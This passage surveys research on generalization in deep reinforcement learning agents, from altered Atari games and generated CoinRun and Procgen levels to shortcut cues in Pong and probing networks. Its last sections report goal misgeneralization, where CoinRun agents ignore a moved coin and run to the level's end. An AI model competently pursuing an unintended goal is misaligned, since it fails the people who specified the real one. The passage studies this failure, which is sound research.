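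People's advantage therefore fell from roughly 1,300 times fewer actions to about 600 times fewer. But Dubey and colleagues had changed only the textures, leaving much else that people could use.

The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. For each version, 120 people recruited online played once, without being told anything about the goal. All versions had the same layout, reward and shortest route, except that one changed the ladder controls.

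| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As in the textured version, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
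| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Two broader assumptions mattered more. People assume that anything that stands out from the background is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Players took much longer when Dubey and colleagues changed the game to make either assumption useless.

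With every visual cue hidden, people took about eleven times as long and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Several players said they could finish only by memorizing the route. Even these players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

These results strongly support one premise of the reply that the test is unfair, which is that people who cope with altered games draw on years of other experience. They also show that a change can badly hurt human players even when it leaves every rule intact. Painting the paddle red hurts pixel agents in the same way, but far more.

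But the experiment measured how fast people learn a new game, and no participant moved from one version to another. It therefore doesn't show whether someone who had mastered the original would fail on the disguised version, as a frozen agent might. The main game was also too large for the learning programs of the time, so people and machines can be compared directly only on the small game.

Researchers could combine the two designs. They could redraw Freeway with plain blocks in place of the cars and chickens, let people learn to cross while the blocks move, and then stop the blocks. People know from experience that parked cars are harmless, but they couldn't apply that knowledge to plain blocks. If they still crossed at once, their success with stopped cars couldn't come from recognizing traffic. If many of them hesitated, the agents' failure when the cars stop would look less like a defect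 specific to deep reinforcement learning.

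## Agents trained on many generated levels

The agents that couldn't cross a road of parked cars had trained on a single version of Freeway. Those who call the test unfair argue that the same learning methods would have produced more adaptable agents from more varied training. Testing this takes far more versions of a game than the Atari cartridges contain, and procedural generation can supply them. An algorithm uses a random number, called a seed, to place the platforms, walls and enemies in each level. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can train an agent on seeds 1 to 500, for example, and test it on others.

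This gave reinforcement learning the separate training and test sets that image recognition had long used. The difference between an agent's two scores is the generalization gap:

generalization gap = average score on training levels − average score on unseen levels.

The agent's weights stay frozen on the unseen levels, as in the zero-shot tests on Atari. But training on many levels gives an agent both the incentive and the data to learn what the levels have in common.

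### Memorized mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small maze game on a grid. The player collects objects that add to the reward and avoids objects that reduce it, and the best possible score in any maze is 2.1. They trained A3C agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. During training, a separate copy of the network played unseen mazes without learning from them.

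They also made a version that agents could only learn by heart. Each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, so an object's appearance gave no clue to its value. The seed determined the reversals, so a given maze always had the same rewards. The table shows average scores for the three best agents in each group, on the easiest type of maze:

| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, unseen | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, unseen |
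|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, every group had a perfect training score, even though the agents trained on 10 mazes had learned nothing that worked elsewhere and those trained on 10,000 had learned the game. A normal Atari score is also a training score, so it can't be used to distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

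With random rewards, the networks memorized 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. This shows that the fairly small networks used in deep reinforcement learning can overfit a lot, which had been in doubt because an agent sees so many different screens. But the same networks, trained with the same algorithm, generalized from 10,000 ordinary mazes without any loss. Whether they memorized or generalized therefore depended on the training data, as we would expect if the unfair-test reply is right.

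Zhang and colleagues then tested sticky actions and random starting places, the usual safeguards against memorization. Agents trained with them did slightly better on unseen mazes but still fitted the random ones almost perfectly. The safeguards also failed to reveal memorization in agents trained without them. An agent trained on only 10 mazes kept a high score on them under sticky actions, although it played badly in new ones. DQN's steady Atari scores under sticky actions therefore show that it reacts to the screen, but not that it could play another level.

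The type of network also mattered. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in the image, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for each position. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, the convolutional agents scored 2.0 on unseen mazes and the fully connected ones 1.6. An object in these mazes has the same value wherever it lies, so applying the same detectors everywhere suits the game. The Schema Networks were built on a much stronger version of this assumption, which let them play with a raised paddle after training on one layout.

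People memorize too, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Someone given a bicycle with reversed steering may need months to relearn how to ride. But people can notice when a habit stops working and start to correct it, which an agent with frozen weights can't do.

### Generated levels and handmade levels

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, published the same year, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained A2C, a close relative of A3C, on generated levels of four games modelled on commercial ones. They wrote a level generator for each game, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Each game also came with five levels made by people.

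One game imitates the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to find a key and leave through a door, and earns extra points for killing enemies. The table compares agents after 60 million training steps:

| Training levels | Handmade level 0 | Handmade level 4 | New generated levels, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Handmade level 0 | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
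| Handmade levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated levels of rising difficulty | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| Best possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent trained on one level nearly mastered it but played the others about as badly as random play. Training on generated levels raised the score on new generated levels to 62% of the maximum. But on handmade level 4, which neither agent had trained on, the agent trained on four handmade levels did twice as well as the agent trained on practically unlimited generated ones. Here, the training levels' resemblance to the test level apparently mattered more than their number.

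The results for Frogs, a version of Frogger, are more extreme. Agents that trained on the hardest generated levels from the start learned nothing. Justesen and colleagues then raised the difficulty by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. Agents trained this way won 57% of new levels at the hardest setting but none of the five handmade levels. One of those has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failures on the other four.

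In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges fireballs, an agent trained on generated levels earned 63% of the maximum on new ones and between 45% and 76% on the handmade levels. This is the best transfer in the study, but it comes from a single training run. Results across the games show that an agent can overfit to a level generator much as it can to a single level.

### CoinRun and a worked gap

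In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI asked how many levels an agent needs to train on. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching a saw, a monster or another hazard ends the attempt. The coin is the only reward, so a score out of 100 is the percentage of levels completed.

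They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, then averaged 10,000 attempts for each score. They used two networks, the three-layer one from DeepMind's 49-game DQN study and a larger one from the IMPALA agent:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Larger network, training | Larger network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
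| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 training levels, the larger network's exact scores were 99.16 on training levels and 80.25 on unseen ones, which gives

generalization gap = 99.16 − 80.25 = 18.91 points.

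This agent failed about one in 120 training levels and one in five unseen levels. It still completed most of the unseen levels, unlike the Breakout agents, which scored almost nothing after a small change. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between its success rates on training and unseen levels was below 2 percentage points, and with an unlimited supply of levels the gap was zero to within the margin of error.

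A small gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels can result from poor play on both. The small network's gap shrank to 1.7 points at 16,000 levels, partly because its training score had dropped by 10 points. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy of random moves would have no gap at all. The gap therefore has to be reported with the score on unseen levels.

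The small network, which has the architecture DeepMind used for DQN, scored lower in training on thousands of CoinRun levels than on 100. Training on more varied versions of Breakout might therefore have helped DQN less than the unfair-test reply suggests, unless its network had also been larger.

Cobbe and colleagues next kept the 500 levels and the larger network and tried the standard remedies for overfitting. The penalty on large weights narrowed the gap noticeably, and dropout narrowed it less. Covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles also helped, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers during training. Combining these two with the weight penalty worked only slightly better than the best of the three alone, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that they address similar causes. Farebrother and colleagues' regularized DQN had lost points on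 its default games, and a researcher who tests only on the training configuration would see that loss but not the benefit.

Randomness during training helped more than any of these. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones raised scores on unseen levels, and so did increasing the small reward that PPO already gave it for keeping its choices unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that random starts helped their maze agents a little without preventing memorization. The CoinRun agents with extra randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

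The number of levels needed varied widely between games. In a second game, RandomMazes, the agent saw only the area around itself and had to remember where it had been. With 1,000 mazes it scored 92 in training and 68 on unseen mazes, and with 16,000 it scored 99 and 87. The gap disappeared only at 128,000 mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version with coins scattered over a larger level, the training score rose from 14.0 with 100 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the easy levels in a large collection, where the agent learns skills that help with the hard ones.

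### Sixteen games and a fixed sequence of levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the follow-up, Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Others resemble Frogger, Ms. Pac-Man and Boulder Dash, and several take place in mazes or caves. The generator sets the layout, artwork and background, and where and when enemies appear.

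The researchers trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted the smaller sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. As in CoinRun-Platforms, training scores in many of the games rose once the set was large enough. For eight of the games, the researchers also trained PPO on a single level, picked by hand for its difficulty. It scored 0 on all eight after 200 million steps. Training on a single level can therefore make a game harder to learn, as well as teach the agent less about other levels.

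In the experiment closest to Atari, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, which they describe as an approximate imitation of ALE training. Every attempt started at level 1, moved on to the next level when the agent completed one, and ended at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. The researchers then put the levels in random order, and scores fell so far that they concluded the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general.

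The imitation is rough, because many Atari games have no sequence of distinct levels. The agents also rarely got past the twentieth level, so each trained on at most about 20 levels, and far more on the early ones than the later ones. The result is therefore more a repeat of the finding about small training sets than evidence that a fixed order has a separate effect. But it shows that an agent can appear to train successfully and still learn very little, even with an algorithm that generalizes well on the same games after training on thousands of levels.

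That contrast is the best evidence so far for the unfair-test reply. The agents trained on few levels can't have failed because PPO is unable to learn anything general about these games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by the organizers of a Procgen contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, also faults the ALE for not requiring agents to generalize meaningfully, which it calls a significant flaw.

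Success on new levels doesn't prove that an agent has a causal model, though. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so an agent that just runs right and avoids hazards scores as well as one that looks for the coin. Other researchers revealed the difference by moving the coin.

### Variety from exploring one environment

An agent can also get more varied experience without generated levels, by trying more things within one environment, as with the random openings in Amidar. Jiang and colleagues isolated this effect on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach a neighbouring corner, four steps along the edge. It earned 2 for arriving and lost 0.04 for each step before that. In the test, it started in a different corner, eight steps from the same goal.

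They used no neural network, only a table with a separate value for every square and move, so the agent couldn't fail by misreading an image. One version mostly took the best known move and sometimes a random one. The other chose the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has made that move from that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Rarely tried moves get a large bonus, so the agent keeps checking squares that its usual route doesn't cross.

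Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training corner. Across 100 runs from the test corner, the version with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the version without it did much worse and its results varied widely. Both had earned equal rewards in training, so the difference came from what they had explored.

However, the agent could have visited the test corner in training. A table can't generalize to squares the agent never tried, so the better version succeeded because it had already visited that corner. Its table resembles the complete one that Witty and colleagues imagined.

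On Procgen, where a table isn't feasible, Jiang and colleagues trained several copies of the part of a network that estimates values. The agent received a bonus for going where the copies disagreed, because it probably lacked experience there. Its median score on unseen levels was almost three times that of the method they started from and competitive with the best published methods. The bonus had to exclude uncertainty from chance in the game. Exploring by total uncertainty did significantly worse, probably because it kept sending the agent to situations that more experience couldn't clarify.

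In Explore-Go, a method from Weltevrede and colleagues, the agent explores only at the start of each training game and learns nothing from that period. In a first-person maze built on the game Doom, Explore-Go left the training score about the same but significantly raised the score on games with new starting points and goals. The comparison counted exploration steps toward the training total, so the Explore-Go agents learned from less data than the ordinary ones.

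An earlier version of the work, *Explore-Go* (2024), also used Procgen. Random moves would not have taken the player far enough in Procgen's games, so the researchers trained a second agent to explore, but they suspected that it didn't do this very well. Useful variety from exploration may therefore be hard to get in large games.

Exploration can also expose an agent only to situations that its training environment contains. A Breakout agent can play the original game in every possible way without seeing the paddle on another row.

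### Gaps compared with random play

A preprint from September 2026 questions what the published gaps measure. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should report the score of random play on the same levels beside every gap. He trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, with three runs for each of two network designs, and tested on 100 unseen levels. Four of the results on unseen levels were:

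| Game | Random play | Agent, actions drawn by probability | Agent, always the most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

The two right-hand columns come from the same weights. PPO learns a probability for each action, and a tester can either draw actions according to those probabilities or always pick the most likely one. In Miner, drawing actions scores about five times as much as random play, while always picking the most likely one scores less than random play. Keshari suggests that an agent that always picks the most likely action may repeat a failing move forever, though he did not isolate this cause. The same could happen to an Atari agent on an altered game, and one that stands still might start playing again if it sometimes chose another action.

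In Heist, where the player collects keys in a maze to reach a gem, the agents did no better than random play on unseen levels. Three times as much training raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve their score on unseen levels. The agents had probably memorized the 200 training levels. Other maze games needed many thousands of levels, so 200 may be too few.

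These results come from one independent researcher, who trained agents for about a third of the 25 million steps that Procgen's designers recommend for the easier setting. Results on Heist and FruitBot might differ after full-length training on more levels, but the comparison with random play is useful however long the agents train. Random play completes about a third of CoinRun levels in this setting, so an agent that completes two thirds of unseen levels has learned less than the raw figure suggests. Random play would probably also complete some of the different levels used in the 2019 CoinRun study.

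### New levels, same rules

Once agents could handle unseen levels, it was no longer plausible that deep reinforcement learning learns only reactions to particular screens. Researchers began to argue about how much variety agents need in training, what kind they need, and whether levels from the same generator as the training levels are a valid test.

Critics can point out that a person who has played a few CoinRun levels would not need 4,000 of them to finish the next one. Cobbe and colleagues write that people generalize seamlessly across such tasks, though they tested no people. By Chollet's definition, an agent that needs so much experience is not very intelligent, even if it ends up doing as well on new levels as on its training levels. This complaint is narrower than the claim that the agent has no causal model, because it concerns how slowly the agent learns, not what it finally knows.

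The generator question is harder to settle. CoinRun draws its training and test levels from the same distribution, so any given kind of level is equally likely in both sets. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents in tasks with continuous movements also generalized better when trained on more seeds. Marcus could call all of this interpolation, since the unseen levels lie within the range of the training levels in every respect that the generator varies. Justesen and colleagues' handmade levels came closer to testing agents outside that range, and the results varied from good in Solarfox to zero in Frogs.

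All the levels of a Procgen game also obey the same rules. Saws kill in every CoinRun level, and the controls never change. Some of the altered Atari games changed the rules, such as the Breakout variant in which the ball passes through the bricks. A generator could include paddle height as a variable, and a raised paddle would then be an ordinary test level, but an agent trained on one height never sees that variation. The Procgen results therefore show that the methods can learn a family of levels when they train on enough of them, but not whether an agent trained on one level should have been able to work out the rest.

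In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) varied much more than the layout. They generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks, in which an agent controls machines made of shapes, joints and motors. Some resemble walking or grasping, and others resemble simple video games. Without further training, an agent trained on these tasks solved some tasks designed by people, which Justesen and colleagues' agents had failed to do in Frogs. Fine-tuning it on a particular task worked better than training a new agent from random weights, and solved some tasks that ordinary training could not. But the laws of motion were the same throughout, and the agent had trained on a huge range of situations before it was tested on new ones.

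The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The large models tested on these games start with broad knowledge from training on huge amounts of text and other data, whereas DQN started from random weights. These models can also use what has happened so far in a game to choose their next moves without changing their weights. In both respects they are closer to Lake and colleagues' human players than to an Atari agent. A high score on these games is evidence that a machine with enough prior experience can adapt to a strange game, but it is little evidence of what an agent learns from Breakout alone.

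## What agents rely on when they play well

An agent's high score on an Atari game or on new CoinRun levels doesn't show which cues it uses. Researchers have tried to identify these cues by examining agents' decisions and networks, and by changing one thing in the game at a time.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles slide up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and a player scores by getting the ball past the other paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents could win while largely ignoring the ball, which most people would say a good player has to watch.

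Delfosse and colleagues noticed this in SCoBots, agents that start from a list of objects. A SCoBot calculates relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. Anyone can follow the chain for a particular screen. On the Pong screen they examined, the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

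A Pong agent can play well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the game makes that paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The two heights had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent that lines up with the opponent is nearly always lined up with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

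To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. SCoBots and pixel-based PPO agents that had trained on ordinary Pong then scored about as badly as random play. DQN agents' scores dropped similarly, and one agent that had easily beaten the opponent could no longer return the ball. In another version, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so the cue fails when the agent needs it, as the ball heads to the agent's side. Delfosse and colleagues count the results from both versions as evidence of the shortcut.

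Hiding the opponent gives weaker evidence about the pixel agents than about the SCoBots. Pixel agents may fail because a screen with one paddle missing is unfamiliar, and a harmless rectangle in the background was enough to ruin A3C's play in Breakout. Making the opponent stand still is a cleaner test because every object looks normal. For the SCoBots, the decision tree also shows directly that they rely on the opponent.

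Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could use the opponent, and they could also play against the invisible opponent. Following the ball therefore worked just as well as following the opponent, and ordinary Pong gave the agents no reason to prefer it. This fits the unfair-test reply. But the agents that relied on the opponent had learned a correlation without the cause behind it, as Marcus would expect. The opponent's paddle moves in response to the ball, and an agent that could use this fact would have switched to the ball when the paddle disappeared.

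### Why the heat maps were misleading

Saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the shortcut. One way to make such a map is to blur or mask a small patch, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the screen. In Pong, the maps for PPO and DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player.

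But a saliency map shows only which parts of the screen matter, not how the network uses them. An agent that moves mainly according to the opponent's position and reacts slightly to the ball could produce the same three bright spots as one that tracks the ball and uses the opponent's position to aim.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already warned about this. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent was doing, but only three came with any further experiment.

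Atrey and colleagues therefore tested three such explanations on A2C agents, using remakes of Breakout and Amidar in which they could change the game. Moving the bricks or an enemy produces a valid game screen, whereas blurring a patch produces a picture that the game could never show, so the network's response to it may mean little.

Atrey and colleagues began with the tunnel in Breakout, which many people took as a sign of planning. The saliency map was bright around the gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent aimed for it. If so, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead it faded when the gap moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The network's response depended on where the gap was, so it had not learned about tunnels in general. However, this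 was not the DQN agent that became famous for tunneling, and the researchers measured the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's character, although it doesn't affect the game. Atrey and colleagues held the score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The maps barely changed, but the agent's reward changed, usually because the agent died earlier. The resets and random numbers did the most damage. Atrey and colleagues raise the possibility that the agent uses the score like a clock to decide its next move, since a rising score tracks progress in a game without randomness. An odd number on the screen could also disturb the network just by being unfamiliar.

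Measurements also did not support the impression people got from the maps that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the agent and its brightness in the maps was weak for all five enemies, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation was almost zero. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers then have to test by changing the game.

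### Moving the pill and changing the floor

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) sets out a general method for such tests, using small grid worlds. One is a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the end of the left or right branch. Agent A trained only on mazes in which one floor always went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

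In mazes like those agent A trained on, both agents nearly always reach the pill, so watching them reveals no difference. The researchers then moved the pill without changing the floor, and changed the floor without moving the pill. The table gives the estimated probabilities for one side of the maze, based on 1,000 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, with the usual floor | 0.996 | 0.996 |
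| Goes left when the researchers put the pill on the left, whatever the floor | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Takes the branch that goes with the floor, wherever the pill is | 0.996 | 0.515 |

The calculation behind the second row is

P(left | pill put on the left) = sum over both floors of P(left | floor, pill on the left) × P(floor).

Each floor is weighted by its overall probability of one half, because moving the pill by hand breaks the link between pill and floor. An agent that always follows the floor would go left every time on one floor and never on the other, so the result would be 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is close to Agent A's 0.536.

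Agent B shows that more varied training can teach an agent the right cue, which supports the reply that the test is unfair. But the maze is far simpler than any Atari game, and Déletang and colleagues designed it around the misleading cue. They point out that finding an unknown cue can be much harder than discovering that an agent relies on the wrong one. In Pong, researchers got the idea of hiding the opponent from a readable decision tree, which a network that learns from pixels doesn't provide.

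### Reading the game from the network

Another approach is to check whether an outside program can read information, such as the ball's position in Breakout, from inside the network. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) tested this on 22 Atari games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used the games' source code to find where the console's memory stores facts such as the positions of the player, the ball and the enemies. They then froze a network and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict each fact from the network's 256 output numbers. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a probe's guesses are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

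The study was mainly about encoders, networks that turn a screen into a compact description and do not play. The best of these learned without any reward, by telling consecutive frames apart from unrelated ones. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also tested PPO agents that had trained for 50 million frames. The table gives F1 scores on frames from a PPO agent's play:

| | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | PPO agent's network | Best encoder trained without rewards |
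|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The encoder's results show that a network of this type can hold most of what a player needs to know about a screen. The PPO agents' networks did not, at least in a form that a linear probe could recover. In every game except Tennis, the trained agent's network scored no better than one with random weights. This seems to support the claim that the agents lack a causal model, but Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary, and probes are poor evidence for or against such a claim.

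A successful probe doesn't prove that an agent uses the information. The untrained network scored 0.38 because even random filters preserve part of the picture, and the probe learns to extract the information from it. A probe could likewise read the ball's position from a Pong agent whose moves depend only on the opponent's paddle.

An unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. A PPO agent in Pong averaged 21 points, the maximum, so its network must respond to the position of something on the screen, yet the probes recovered almost nothing. The probes had to predict an object's exact position, but the agent only has to choose between up and down, so its network can discard exact positions and keep whatever determines the move. Even a perfect probe score would show only that the network holds the objects' current positions, while a causal model also has to predict what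 would happen if they changed.

### Editing the network and the diversity hypothesis

The direct way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to remove it and see how the agent's play changes. In 2020, researchers did this with a PPO agent that had trained on generated CoinRun levels for about 2 billion steps and failed about one level in 200. They found patterns of activity in one of the network's middle layers that responded to particular kinds of object, such as saws, enemies and coins. They then changed some weights by hand to make the agent blind to saws.

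After an edit meant to hide saws from the agent, the share of levels it lost to them rose from 0.37% to 12.76% over 10,000 levels, and its losses to enemies did not increase. A different edit, meant to hide enemies moving left, raised the losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. The network had therefore been using the patterns these edits targeted to avoid danger. It also had some other way to detect saws, because the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them when the researchers made them truly invisible.

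The researchers found interpretable features only in agents trained on many game levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. They reasoned that an agent trained on few game levels gains nothing by learning general features, because memorizing works just as well.

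To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how often each of eight features in each network picked out the same kind of object and affected the score estimate in a sensible way. The table gives averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
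| 100 | 63 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 | 70–96 |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. Interpretable features became common at roughly the point where agents began to play new levels well. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained in each level, and its network responded to irrelevant objects in the background. Agents playing Amidar may have used the displayed score in a similar way.

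The ratings are subjective, as the spread of 4% to 53% for the agents trained on 100 levels shows. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear to them. The researchers describe the hypothesis as highly unproven. They also varied the game's artwork, but this didn't make the network's response to fine visual detail easier to interpret.

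If the hypothesis is right, an agent trained on one fixed Atari game should have few readable features, which fits the probes' poor results on PPO agents. The kind of variation also matters. In CoinRun, only the layout varies, and the researchers found clear features for objects but only tangled ones in the layers that combine objects. Training on thousands of levels may therefore teach an agent to detect objects well without teaching it equally general knowledge of how they affect one another.

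### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

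Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun agents' behavior goal misgeneralization, which means playing competently in a new setting but pursuing an unintended goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible, as when the Amidar agent stood still. Kangaroo is also a different case, because the game rewarded agents for punching monkeys, whereas the CoinRun agents earned little reward for running past the coin.

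To distinguish goal misgeneralization from a capability failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ that an agent took:

p_agent(τ) = sum over possible goals R of P(τ | the agent pursues R) × prior probability of R

p_device(τ) = sum over fixed rules d of P(τ | the agent follows d) × prior probability of d

An agent's behavior may come from pursuing a goal (p_agent) or from a fixed rule that chooses each move from what is directly in front of the agent (p_device). If the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers checked this with paths they had scripted on a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker, while a path that wandered after an unfamiliar start had a probability of 0.07. The researchers admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical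 for larger games.

*CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a way to correct the problem, reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A player running right will often hit the coin by accident. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the paper reports that it ran past the coin without looking for it. Langosco and colleagues instead used as their baseline the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents touched the coin slightly more often than that, so it may have had some influence on them.

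PPO trains an estimate of future reward alongside the policy, and Langosco and colleagues examined both. On 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. They then built levels with an end wall that the player could walk through. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the estimate had learned to be high near the wall, but neither had learned that the coin produces the reward.

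The network in the editing experiment did respond to coins. Its estimated chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% because it falsely detected a coin in a background shape beside a wall. That network trained for ten times as long, on an earlier version of CoinRun, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was randomly placed in only 2% of the training levels, and raising that percentage helped further. That 2% would be 2,000 levels if those agents also trained on 100,000. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins anywhere else. Success this far outside the training range is harder to dismiss as interpolation than success on ordinary new levels.

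### Trouble for both arguments

The CoinRun test with a moved coin weakens the claim that agents have no causal model. The agent earned little reward, but it still used much of what it had learned about the game, avoiding saws and enemies in levels it had never seen. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that it understood nothing. Supporters of the claim can reply that the agent collected the coin in thousands of levels without learning that the coin causes the reward, which is the most important causal fact in CoinRun.

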